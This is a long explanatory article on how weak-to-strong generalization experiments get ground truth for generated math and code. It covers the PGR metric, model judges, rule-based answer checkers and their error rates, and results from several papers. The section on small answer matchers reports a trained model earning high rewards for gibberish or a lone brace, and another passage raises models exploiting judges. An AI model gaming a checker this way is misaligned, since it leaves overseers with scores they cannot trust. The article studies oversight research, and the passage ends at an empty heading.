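# Tasks with checkable answers as ground truth for weak-to-strong experiments on generated text

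## What does a weak-to-strong experiment need a ground truth for?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns only from the flawed output of a less capable one and still ends up better than its teacher. Researchers study it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect to face later, when people can no longer reliably judge a model's answers. Developers steer language models largely through human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This method needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when raters no longer can, for instance when a model writes a million lines of intricate code and nobody can judge whether it is safe to run.

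A weak-to-strong experiment is an analogy, which researchers can test now, for humans overseeing a system more capable than they are. A small model stands in for the human, and a large model stands in for the system. The experimenters score the results against correct answers, which are the ground truth. For a multiple-choice quiz, these answers come with the dataset. For a model that writes essays, proofs or programs, researchers have to decide where the answers come from, and that decision affects what the final score means.

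### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, working with models from the GPT-4 family, split each dataset in half. On the first half, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the correct labels (fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples). This small model is the weak supervisor, and its score on a separate test set is the weak floor. The weak supervisor then labelled the second half, making some mistakes. Next, they fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on only those weak labels. Training the student on all the weak labels, without selecting or correcting them, is called naive fine-tuning. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling, a rough estimate of what the large model can do with error-free supervision.

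Ground truth is used to train the weak supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to score the results on the test set. Only the scoring always requires it. The weak supervisor can come from elsewhere. Burns and colleagues suggest third-grade schoolchildren as a source of labels, and *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used small off-the-shelf models without further training for its general-knowledge and maths questions, though it did need correct answers from other datasets to train a filter that picks out the more reliable weak labels. An experimenter who only wants to know whether the student beat its supervisor doesn't need the ceiling model either.

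The student must not see the ground truth, and researchers should not use it to make any decision about the student's training. Burns and colleagues found that when the student is much larger than its supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rises and then falls as it begins to fit the supervisor's mistakes. On their language tasks, using the correct answers to choose the best moment to stop raised the measured recovery by 15 percentage points over the student at the end of training. They call this "cheating" because no such answers would be available in the situation they want to imitate. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the setup with open models, chose the stopping point using a validation set labeled only with the weak supervisor's predictions.

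Ground truth can also influence the methods indirectly. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, so they may have fitted the methods to the test to some degree. As a safeguard, they left their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

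PGR = (student score − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

In a hypothetical experiment, the weak supervisor gets 40% of the test questions right, the strong student gets 55%, and the ceiling model gets 70%. The student has covered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5.

A PGR of 1 means that weak supervision did as well as correct supervision. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI point out that a student that learned its training task perfectly would score exactly 0, because it would copy every error the supervisor made. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student imitating its supervisor somewhat imperfectly.

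PGR can be below 0 or above 1. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one comparison method had a PGR of −10.76% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, meaning the student did worse than the model that taught it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), where models act in simulated environments, one student passed its ceiling. PGR also depends on the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. EleutherAI dropped four of their 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, which left almost no gap to recover. In the invented case, lowering the ceiling from 70% to 60% would raise the PGR from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the student's gain would still be 15 points.

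Some papers report a figure that looks like PGR but is calculated differently. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for example, measure "recovery" from the untrained student's score rather than the weak supervisor's. In one of their maths runs, the weak supervisor scored 4.27%, the student scored 10.9% before training and 19.6% after training on randomly selected weak labels, and the ceiling was 22.9%. Their recovery is (19.6 − 10.9)/(22.9 − 10.9), or 72.5%, while PGR for the same run is 0.82. The student would have had a PGR of about 0.36 before any training, because PGR counts what the student could already do as a gain from weak supervision. Where the student starts well above its supervisor, the untrained student is probably the more informative baseline.

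### When the student writes its own answer

All of this is easy to run when the answers are fixed labels, because scoring only requires comparing the predicted label with the correct one. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no tasks. They split each multiple-choice question into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, labeled 1 if the candidate was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. They also replaced the model's usual output layer, which picks the next word, with one that has two outputs.

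Comparing free text with a stored answer is an unreliable way to grade it. Two students asked why the sky is blue may write correct paragraphs with hardly a phrase in common, while a third copies most of a correct paragraph but gets the physics backwards. The comparison would fail the two correct answers and might pass the wrong one. Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks, in which the student model writes its own output, to future work; their only generative task was chess, where the output is a single move. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, two years later, still uses question sets converted to binary labels.

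At least one important result on labels can't carry over to generated text in its original form. The method that did best on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues trains the student on both the weak label and the student's own current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues note that the balancing step is practical only when there are few classes, so it can't be applied to a batch of essays, which aren't yes-or-no answers.

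A weak supervisor for a generative task also has to supply something other than a label. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), it supplies unreliable demonstrations, which the student imitates, and unreliable comparisons between pairs of texts. The training procedure uses the comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace with model-written alternatives, then retrains the student from scratch on the revised set. Whatever form the supervision takes, the experimenter still needs a way to judge the quality of the student's final text, and there are broadly two.

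### Model judges

A model judge is a language model, usually stronger than the student, that grades or compares texts. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) offers a typical example, although its weak-to-strong method steers a model while it generates and trains no student. GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 10 for overall quality, using criteria that include harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. The paper's main evaluation used a reward model, which predicts human preferences, and the GPT-4o scores were added to check whether the gains were specific to that reward model.

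A weak-to-strong experiment can use a judge that is stronger than the student, as long as the judge only scores the test. The judge then plays the same role as an answer key. Neither such a judge nor correct labels will exist in the future that the experiment stands in for, but Burns and colleagues openly allow themselves to use correct labels for scientific purposes.

A judge's verdict is a much worse answer key than correct labels because it is itself a model output. If the judge and the student share a blind spot, the score goes up and nothing in the experiment reveals the error. The ceiling also changes its meaning, since a model trained on the judge's favourite texts has learned to produce what the judge scores highly rather than to do the task. A stronger judge may also not exist. *SwS* (2025), which generates new maths problems aimed at a model's weak spots, normally gets its reference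 answers from a powerful model, but acknowledges that no stronger model is available for the top-performing one. An experiment that relies on a stronger judge can therefore only use students that are weaker than the best available model.

A judge can be useful even if it is weaker than the model it grades. In *RLSR* (2025), GPT-4o graded the work of a smaller model that specialised in reasoning. On a benchmark of integration problems, GPT-4o scored 42% and the smaller model 50%. After training with GPT-4o's grades as the reward, the smaller model reached 67% on the validation set. But integration is a favourable case, because finding an integral is hard and checking one only takes differentiation. It is not obvious that the same holds for a policy memo. *RLSR* also leaves open whether models get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at detecting it.

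### Checkers

The alternative is a checker, a program that decides whether an output is correct. Its result does not depend on whether the student is more capable than any available model, but it only works on some tasks. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), programs can compare mathematical answers with known solutions and can compile and test code, but creative writing and open-ended questions have no deterministic check, so a learned score for them remains a proxy.

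For mathematics, the dataset stores a reference answer to each problem, say 84, and the checker usually extracts the student's final answer and compares it with the reference. Uzunoğlu and colleagues count an exact match as correct. The student can write any amount of working before its answer, but the working doesn't affect the score, so a page of free text is almost as easy to score as a label.

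Checking code does not require a stored solution. Each problem comes with a test suite, which is a set of inputs and the results that a correct program should produce. The checker runs the student's program on the inputs and compares its outputs with those results, so two programs with entirely different designs can both pass. The check covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise.

Proofs and games have rules that a program can apply directly. If the student writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, the proof checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones, without needing a reference proof. In a game, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Simulated environments work similarly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* scores the model by the reward it collects or the share of tasks it completes.

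All these programs give a verdict on a finished text, which is enough for testing. The ceiling model can be trained on correct worked examples, or by reinforcement learning, which needs only the verdicts. In GRPO, the algorithm that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use for maths, the student writes a group of attempts at the same problem and each attempt receives a reward, for example 1 if the checker passes it and 0 if not. An attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With two passes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the student more likely to write whatever it wrote in the successful attempts.

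*SwS* also includes a weak-to-strong variant of the same method, in which a generally weaker model writes the reference answers. The student trains on problems with these answers, some of which are wrong, and only the test uses the correct reference answers.

### Writing a solution and labelling one

Papers report results on "math" and "code" for two different tasks. In a generative task, the student writes the solution, while in solution labelling it labels someone else's solution as right or wrong.

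In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues have AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. Two of their three testbeds, "math verification" and "coding verification", are solution labelling tasks. For maths, the training problems come from DAPO-Math-17K and the harder test problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American competition for school students. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also test on AIME problems, but there the student model has to solve them. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about one time in a thousand, compared with half the time on a balanced labelling task.

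Both cases use the same PGR formula, but it measures a different gap in each. A PGR of 0.5 on solution labelling means that weak supervision brought out half of the large model's extra ability to recognise a correct solution. It doesn't measure how well the model would write one, which can differ from how well it recognises one.

Labelling matters to the purpose of these experiments because much of what Burns and colleagues want from a superhuman model is classification: whether code is safe to execute, whether a statement is true, whether a behaviour follows the user's instruction. A good enough classifier could act as the reward model for training a system that writes. But that training would push the system towards texts that the classifier scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Burns and colleagues did not run this step even for their own reward models, and they list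 it among the open problems.

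## How is a math answer checked by program, and where does the check err?

A program that checks math answers has to find the final answer in a page of working and decide whether it means the same as the reference answer. It can err by passing a wrong answer (a false accept) or by failing a correct one (a false reject). The errors of programs built from hand-written rules are mostly false rejects, usually caused by how the student wrote the answer.

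### From a page of working to a verdict

The checker starts by extracting the final answer. Experimenters ask the model to finish in a fixed way, usually by putting the answer in a box (a command in LaTeX, which typesets formulas) or in a set closing phrase, and the checker searches for that pattern. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, used to look only for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists answers that this search missed, including a 5 that a model had boxed in the middle of its last sentence.

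Its replacement, Math-Verify, is less strict. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it tries patterns from most specific to most general, gives priority to the match nearest the end of the text, and normally returns the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression.

The checker then normalises the notation by removing meaningless differences, such as spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop, and compares the two answers, often in several stages. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four checkers. One of them first tests whether the two strings are identical. If they aren't, it evaluates both as numbers and accepts a relative difference of up to 0.0001. If that fails too, it passes both to SymPy, an open-source algebra program. A symbolic check can subtract one expression from the other and see whether the result simplifies to zero, as it does for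 (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

Numerical and symbolic comparison tend to err in opposite directions. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations from data, uses both. Its symbolic check can reject equal formulas because the algebra program may fail to simplify their difference to zero, but it doesn't accept unequal ones. Its numerical check, which evaluates the formulas at 1,000 random points, can accept formulas that are close but unequal. The numerical check took 0.03 seconds on average, and the symbolic check took 2.55 seconds.

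### One half, written five ways

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2. A simple checker takes the contents of the last box in the text, strips spaces and full stops, and compares the result with the reference first as a string, then as a number, then as a symbolic expression. The number stage can read decimals and fractions. Five students reach the right answer but write it differently.

| Student's output | What the checker does | Verdict |
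|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in the box | The strings differ, but the numbers are equal | Accepted at the number stage |
| 2/4 in the box | The strings differ, but both fractions evaluate to 0.5 | Accepted at the number stage |
| 50% in the box | Neither the number stage nor the symbolic stage can read the percent sign | Rejected after all three stages |
| x = 1/2 in the box | The number stage finds no plain number, and the symbolic stage finds an equation where it needs a value | Rejected at the symbolic stage |
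| 1/2 in a sentence, and an intermediate result of 3 in the box | Extraction returns 3, which fails every comparison | Rejected because of extraction |

A rule that divides percentages by 100 would let the check accept the third student's answer, and a rule that keeps only the right-hand side of an equation would let it accept the fourth's. But such rules can cause new errors. If a question asks for a percentage and the stored answer is 50, the first rule turns a correct "50%" into 0.5, which the check then marks wrong.

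Real checkers disagree on these cases. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's default configuration accepted all 20 answers with a percent sign, but a configuration restricted to plain expressions accepted none. The default configuration also accepted every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4, while two other checkers rejected them all and the three-stage checker returned no verdict because its parser failed. Xin doesn't count the two checkers' rejections as defects, since neither was claimed to handle such fractions.

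Looser extraction would accept the fifth student's answer, but it would also accept some wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports a test of progressively stricter checkers on 120 wrong maths answers. A checker that took the first number in the text passed 100 of them. Requiring an explicit final-answer marker cut this to 28, and tighter matching of numbers cut it to zero.

### How often the rules err

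In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets and collected 8,000 answers from language models. GPT-4o labelled each answer as matching the reference or not. Two people labelled a separate sample of 1,000 answers and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers of one strong reasoning model.

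At least 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checkers rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers, depending on the checker and dataset. The checker that relies mainly on string matching rejected 14% on average, while the two that also interpret LaTeX rejected 7% to 8%. One rejected answer was 45° where the reference was π/4. On general-science questions, where answers are more varied, the three checkers rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

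Huang and colleagues also found that false rejects become more common as the answering model gets stronger. They attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are hard to match with rules. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the same checker may therefore wrongly reject answers from the student and the ceiling model more often than answers from the weak supervisor.

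Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and had two language models recheck them. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The share of correct answers that a checker rejects can be much lower. If a checker passes 800 correct answers out of 1,000 and rejects the other 200, of which 77 (38.5%) are correct, it has rejected 77 of 877 correct answers, or about 9%. The most common cause of these errors in *TinyV* was ordinary words in one of the two answers being compared, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as an interval against an inequality.

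These mistakes also affect training. Early in the GRPO runs that Xu and colleagues examined, the checker found no correct attempt for half of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35%. Because GRPO compares attempts within a group, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt gets a reward of 0. A ceiling model trained this way may therefore learn less than it could have.

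Xin measured false rejects without a judge. A program rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. For Math-Verify's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, it accepted the LaTeX code for 1/2 but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. Models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates, so we can't use the percentages to predict how many points a student would lose. But the differences between checkers do show that two papers reporting "accuracy" on the same problems may have measured different things.

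The audit also found that the three-stage checker wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. The checker permits a relative difference of 0.0001, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. It rejected all off-by-one answers when the reference answer was below 10,000. The fault therefore doesn't affect AIME answers, which stop at 999, but it does affect counting problems with large answers.

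### A small model as answer matcher

A language model can compare the answers instead. This brings back a model judge, but its job is much narrower than grading an essay. The matcher sees the reference answer and the student's final answer and decides only whether they are equivalent. It doesn't have to solve the problem, so it can be far weaker than the student. It can also handle answer forms that most rules can't, such as the disjoint ranges and multiple valid tuples that *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) lists as difficult for Math-Verify.

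Huang and colleagues ran the rules first and used the model only when the rules rejected an answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter matcher, the average share of correct answers that passed rose from 93% to 96%, while the share of passed answers that were correct fell from 99.5% to 98%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on rewards from this combination averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the rewards came from the rules alone.

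A language model checking answers alone can make more errors of both kinds than a rule-based checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that, on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and found the same general pattern, in which rules tend to reject correct answers and models tend to accept wrong ones. Among the exceptions is a reward model cited in the survey, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

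Students can also learn to produce wrong outputs that a matcher accepts. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small matcher to recognise more correct answers, it did better on the static test. But after about 450 training iterations, the model being trained with it began to get high rewards for outputs such as a single opening brace or long strings of gibberish, while GPT-4o's scores for the same model fell steeply. The rewards from a matcher that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

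This danger is much smaller when the matcher only scores the final test. Even then, it seems a reasonable compromise to run the rules first and inspect a sample of the answers that only the matcher accepted.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Better matching can't fix a wrong stored answer. The checker then fails every correct output and passes only outputs that repeat the error. Hard problems are especially prone to this error because few people can check their answers.

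Mathematicians wrote and vetted the very difficult problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, but many still had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI doesn't separate wrong reference answers from faulty problem statements, so the 42% can't be read as the rate of wrong answers.

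FrontierMath also shows that grading errors remain even when extracting the answer is almost trivial. Models submit a short Python function that returns the answer as a number or another object of a specified type, so the checker doesn't have to search through prose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a grader fault, discovered in January 2026, that had affected scores on one of the hardest problems. After regrading, five model configurations got credit for that problem.

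A faulty check can also contaminate experiments that need wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's answers that had been marked wrong as deliberately bad training labels. On inspection, 16.4% of those answers were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Problems chosen for short answers

Choosing problems with short, unique answers is the simplest way to avoid these errors. A whole number leaves little room for differences in notation, and a unique answer means the checker never has to recognise a second correct one. Dataset builders evidently favour such problems. Xin found set and interval notation in only 0.1% of the answers drawn from existing maths datasets, and had to generate artificial examples to test how checkers handle them.

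This choice leaves out a lot of mathematics. A proof has no final answer to extract, and neither does an explanation of why a method works. A request for an example with some property may have infinitely many correct answers, and a single stored answer can't represent them all. A request to prove a known formula can't become a short-answer problem, since the question already contains the answer.

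Requiring numerical answers may also favour certain skills. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contributor to several competitions argues that creative problems with numerical answers are possible in principle but surprisingly hard to write. The contributor also argues that the main idea of an AIME problem is usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly under time pressure. This is one person's experience, but if it is right, a student could score well on such problems and still be poor at finding a proof.

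Benchmarks of proofs need a different kind of check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ask models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean. People can instead grade proofs written in ordinary prose. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met for two days to grade AI-written proofs and still found some of them borderline.

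Leaving out problems whose answers are hard to check also affects what a model learns. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on problems with easily checked answers did poorly on problems with hard-to-check answers. A weak-to-strong result on problems with whole-number answers may therefore not hold for other maths problems, even those with a definite answer.

### When the student copies the supervisor's format

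In weak-to-strong experiments, a naively fine-tuned student learns to reproduce the supervisor's whole text, including the way it presents its final answer. If a small supervisor often omits the box around its answer, the student may learn to omit it too. The checker then marks the student's correct answers wrong, and the student appears to have learned nothing from its supervisor.

The leaderboard's correction suggests how large such an effect could be, though it involved no weak supervision. When Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models with Math-Verify, the average score rose by 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled because the old program couldn't read the boxed answers those models usually gave.

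The opposite mistake can also occur when an untrained student solves many problems but writes its answers in a form the checker can't read. Training on the supervisor's boxed solutions, even wrong ones, can then raise the student's score just by teaching it to box its answers. To tell these cases apart, experimenters can count how often the checker fails to extract an answer from the supervisor, the ceiling model, and the student before and after training. They can also rescore the same outputs with a second checker, which requires no further training.

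Answer format also affects training when the weak supervisor writes the reference answers for reinforcement learning, as in the weak-to-strong variant of *SwS*. If the supervisor writes "50%" and the student answers "1/2", a strict checker gives a reward of 0 even though both are correct. The student then gets a reward only when it uses the supervisor's notation.

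## What have weak-to-strong experiments on math problems found?

A strong model that learns math from a weaker model's solutions usually outperforms its supervisor, but with naive fine-tuning the gain is often small, and sometimes the student does worse. Most of the large recoveries come from experiments that discard solutions likely to be wrong before training the student. A few of these students have outscored the strong ceiling.

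The student can imitate everything in a wrong solution, including the misread question, the faulty step and the wrong answer, whereas a wrong label gives it only one wrong bit. This may be why results from labelling tasks don't carry over well to generated solutions.

### Keeping the solutions two models agree on

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, ran an early experiment of this kind on two sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Like Burns and colleagues, they split the training problems in half, with 7,000 in each half for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH. The weak model learned from correct worked solutions to the first half. The strong student, Llama2-70b, got only the questions from the second half and whatever the weak model wrote in answer to them. Three small models took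 turns as supervisor: Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

Naive fine-tuning helped little. On GSM8K with Llama2-7b as the supervisor, the weak floor was 33.81% and the student reached 42.38%, a PGR of 22.47%. On MATH with Gemma-2b as the supervisor, the student scored 10.0% and the supervisor 11.6%, although the student was 35 times larger. The difference is only 8 of the 500 test problems, so it is little evidence that a student can end up worse than its supervisor, but this student clearly did not improve on it.

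The researchers then selected solutions by agreement between the two models, which requires no answer key. The weak model wrote a solution to every question in the second half. The untrained student did the same, with four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt as examples. A question stayed in the training set only if both models gave the same final answer. There are many ways to get a maths problem wrong, so two different models that give the same answer are more likely to be right. If both make the same mistake, the wrong solution passes the filter.

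With Llama2-7b as the supervisor on GSM8K, 89.82% of the answers that passed were correct, although the model solved only about a third of the test problems. The student can then train on the supervisor's agreed solutions, its own, or both. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues added a second round in which two of the newly trained students replaced the two solvers. The best student reached 63.76% accuracy, a PGR of 78.53%.

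That student had trained mainly on solutions the strong model had generated. The supervisor had supplied the examples in the prompt and helped determine which solutions to keep. Prompting also accounts for much of the final score. With Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt, the student scored 56.48% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning and, at best, 60.12% afterwards.

To measure how much an answer key would add, Yang and colleagues also trained the student on only the supervisor solutions with correct final answers. On GSM8K, with Llama2-7b as the supervisor, this student scored 54.21%. One round of agreement filtering did nearly as well, at 53.68%. The gap was larger with Gemma-2b, a weaker supervisor, where the student scored 42.91% with filtering and 46.40% with the answer key.

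The filter is less useful on MATH, where the two models rarely give the same answer. With Gemma-2b, only 448 of the 6,000 questions passed. To get enough training data, the researchers added randomly chosen questions that failed the filter, and about 30% of the final answers in the enlarged set were correct. Even so, the best student supervised by Gemma-2b had a PGR of 64.52%, compared with −25.81% for naive fine-tuning.

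### Learning from the supervisor's mistakes

In a second stage, Yang and colleagues used the solutions that the filter would discard. They applied preference training, which takes pairs of solutions to the same question and makes the student more likely to produce the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

To build the pairs without an answer key, they had the student from the first stage solve each question ten times. They treated an answer as correct if at least six attempts gave it, and dropped the question if no answer reached six. If the supervisor's answer matched the majority answer, they labeled its solution as preferred and one of the student's attempts with a different answer as rejected. If it didn't match, they labeled the supervisor's solution as rejected and one of the student's attempts with the majority answer as preferred.

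One question says that John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The supervisor overlooked the word "twice" and answered 15. The student's majority answer was 25, so the student learned from this pair of answers to avoid this mistake.

On GSM8K with Llama2-7b, this stage raised the score from 62.62% to 68.16%. It started from the student trained on both kinds of solution, which produced more varied attempts than the best first-stage student. The supervisor's solutions seem to be essential. When both solutions in every pair came from the student, the score fell slightly to 62.40%, while the same algorithm reached 66.19% with pairs that included the supervisor's solutions.

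On MATH, the preference method ORPO raised scores by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points across the three supervisors, while DPO, another preference method, lowered them by 1.4 to 2.6. The student's majority answer is less reliable on hard problems, so more of the preference pairs favor a wrong answer.

### When the student passes the ceiling

After preference training with ORPO, the student did better than the strong ceiling on the two hardest levels of MATH, which make up 262 of the 500 test problems. The ceiling model had trained on the dataset's own correct solutions, but the student had seen neither those solutions nor the stored answers, and more than half of the final answers in its first-stage training data were wrong. Over the whole MATH test, the student scored 15% to 17%, depending on the supervisor, which is below the ceiling of about 17.8% implied by the published PGR figures.

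The student and the ceiling model differed in training method as well as data quality, so comparing them doesn't show that weak supervision taught the student more than ground truth could have. The ceiling model learned only by imitating one correct worked solution per problem, whereas the student trained on its own attempts and saw wrong solutions marked as wrong. The ceiling therefore shows what the strong model can do after copying good solutions, which may be well below what it can do after better training on the same problems.

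A fairer ceiling model would be trained in the same two stages as the student, but with the true answers in place of the guessed ones. Any remaining gap between the two models would then come from errors in the supervision. A higher ceiling would lower the PGR of students that are still below it. With a GSM8K ceiling of 80% instead of about 72%, the best first-stage student's PGR would fall from 79% to 65%.

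### Choosing problems for stronger students

Yang and colleagues also tried a newer student model, Llama3-70b, on GSM8K and MATH. In preliminary tests, a few examples in the prompt already brought out most of its ability, leaving very little for a weak supervisor to elicit. Further fine-tuning added little or made the model worse, which they attributed to unstable training.

Yang and colleagues therefore moved to OlympicArena, a very difficult set of questions from several disciplines, released after Llama3-70b. An off-the-shelf Llama3-8b-instruct supervised the larger model on 6,020 questions. On the 313 test questions, the supervisor scored 11.82% and the naively fine-tuned student 12.46%, a difference of two questions. The best student after both stages scored 15.65%, ten questions more than the naive one. Most of this gain came from preference training, since the best student after the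 filtering stage scored 13.10%. The paper reports no ceiling for this test, so PGR cannot be calculated.

The same difficulty arises with a 2026 model on harder problems. The student in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, has only 8 billion parameters but solved 71.67% of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems before receiving any help. Older sets such as GSM8K probably leave little room for a student like this to improve, and even less for a much larger one.

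Before choosing a dataset, experimenters should therefore measure how well the student does with a good prompt and train a ceiling model. The dataset is useful only if the ceiling model clearly outperforms both the prompted student and the supervisor. The problems also can't be so hard that the supervisor almost never solves them, because filtering would then leave very little correct material. They should preferably be newer than the student, which may otherwise have seen the answers in its original training data. If no such dataset exists, researchers can use a student that hasn't yet been trained to reason, though the results will be less informative about the strongest current models.

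### How much to throw away

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used Llama 3 70B as the student on GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, the easier set, the student had little room to improve on its supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 74.8% against a ceiling of 80.36%. Naive fine-tuning brought the student to 75.2%, a PGR of 7.19%.

They attribute this poor result to overfitting, in which the student learns the supervisor's errors, as Burns and colleagues also observed. *Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation*, a workshop paper, offers the related explanation that learning from weak supervision implicitly pulls the student's behaviour towards the weak model's. To counter this, the paper proposes having the student write the solutions and the weak teacher evaluate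 them, which keeps the student closer to its own starting point.

Shi and colleagues still trained the student to imitate the supervisor's solutions, but filtered them using only the supervisor's confidence. The supervisor solves each question ten times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The student trains only on questions where this confidence reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the Llama 3 student scored 80.28% on GSM8K, almost equal to the ceiling.

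But a stricter filter isn't always better. When the researchers kept only the MATH questions on which all ten attempts agreed, the student scored 22.6%, lower than its supervisor's 23.8%. A strict filter keeps the questions that are easy for the supervisor. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the training questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. The student then had cleaner solutions to train on, but few were for questions like those in the harder half of the test.

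A second stage brings back some of the hard questions. The newly trained student, now better than its supervisor, answers each discarded question ten times, and the researchers again keep the confident answers. They then retrain the original strong model on the combined set. With this method, Llama 3 reached 81.50% on GSM8K and 35.2% on MATH, above the ceilings of 80.36% and 33.2%. When DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B, the student exceeded the ceiling on MATH but not on GSM8K.

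These are the best results from many combinations of thresholds, and picking the best combination requires an answer key. For Llama 3 on MATH, Shi and colleagues tried 15 combinations in the second stage, with scores from 27.0% to 35.2%, and only three exceeded the ceiling. The best threshold on MATH also varied widely, from 70% for Llama 3 in the first stage to 30% for DeepSeek, and a DeepSeek student with a 90% threshold barely beat its supervisor. Shi and colleagues leave automatic threshold selection to future work. Until someone develops a way to do it, these results reflect what filtering can achieve with a lucky or well-informed choice, much like the gains Burns and colleagues got by using correct answers to decide when to stop training.

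### Solutions without working

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the student needs to see the teacher's reasoning. They repeated the naive experiment with solutions that contained only a final answer. On GSM8K, the teacher scored 14.6%, the student 13.64% and the ceiling 30.93%. The student did slightly worse than its teacher, whereas it had done slightly better when the solutions included written reasoning.

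They suggest that a student can learn something from the sound steps of a solution even when its answer is wrong, whereas a wrong answer without any steps teaches only the error. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited, since the teacher's and student's scores differ by only about 13 of the 1,319 test questions. The study also reports a similar failure on MATH, but that row of its results can't be right, because it repeats the teacher and ceiling scores from GSM8K and its PGR of −31.8% doesn't follow from the other numbers in the row. Only the GSM8K result therefore supports the claim that weak-to-strong generalization fails without written reasoning.

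### Supervisors that have learned to reason at length

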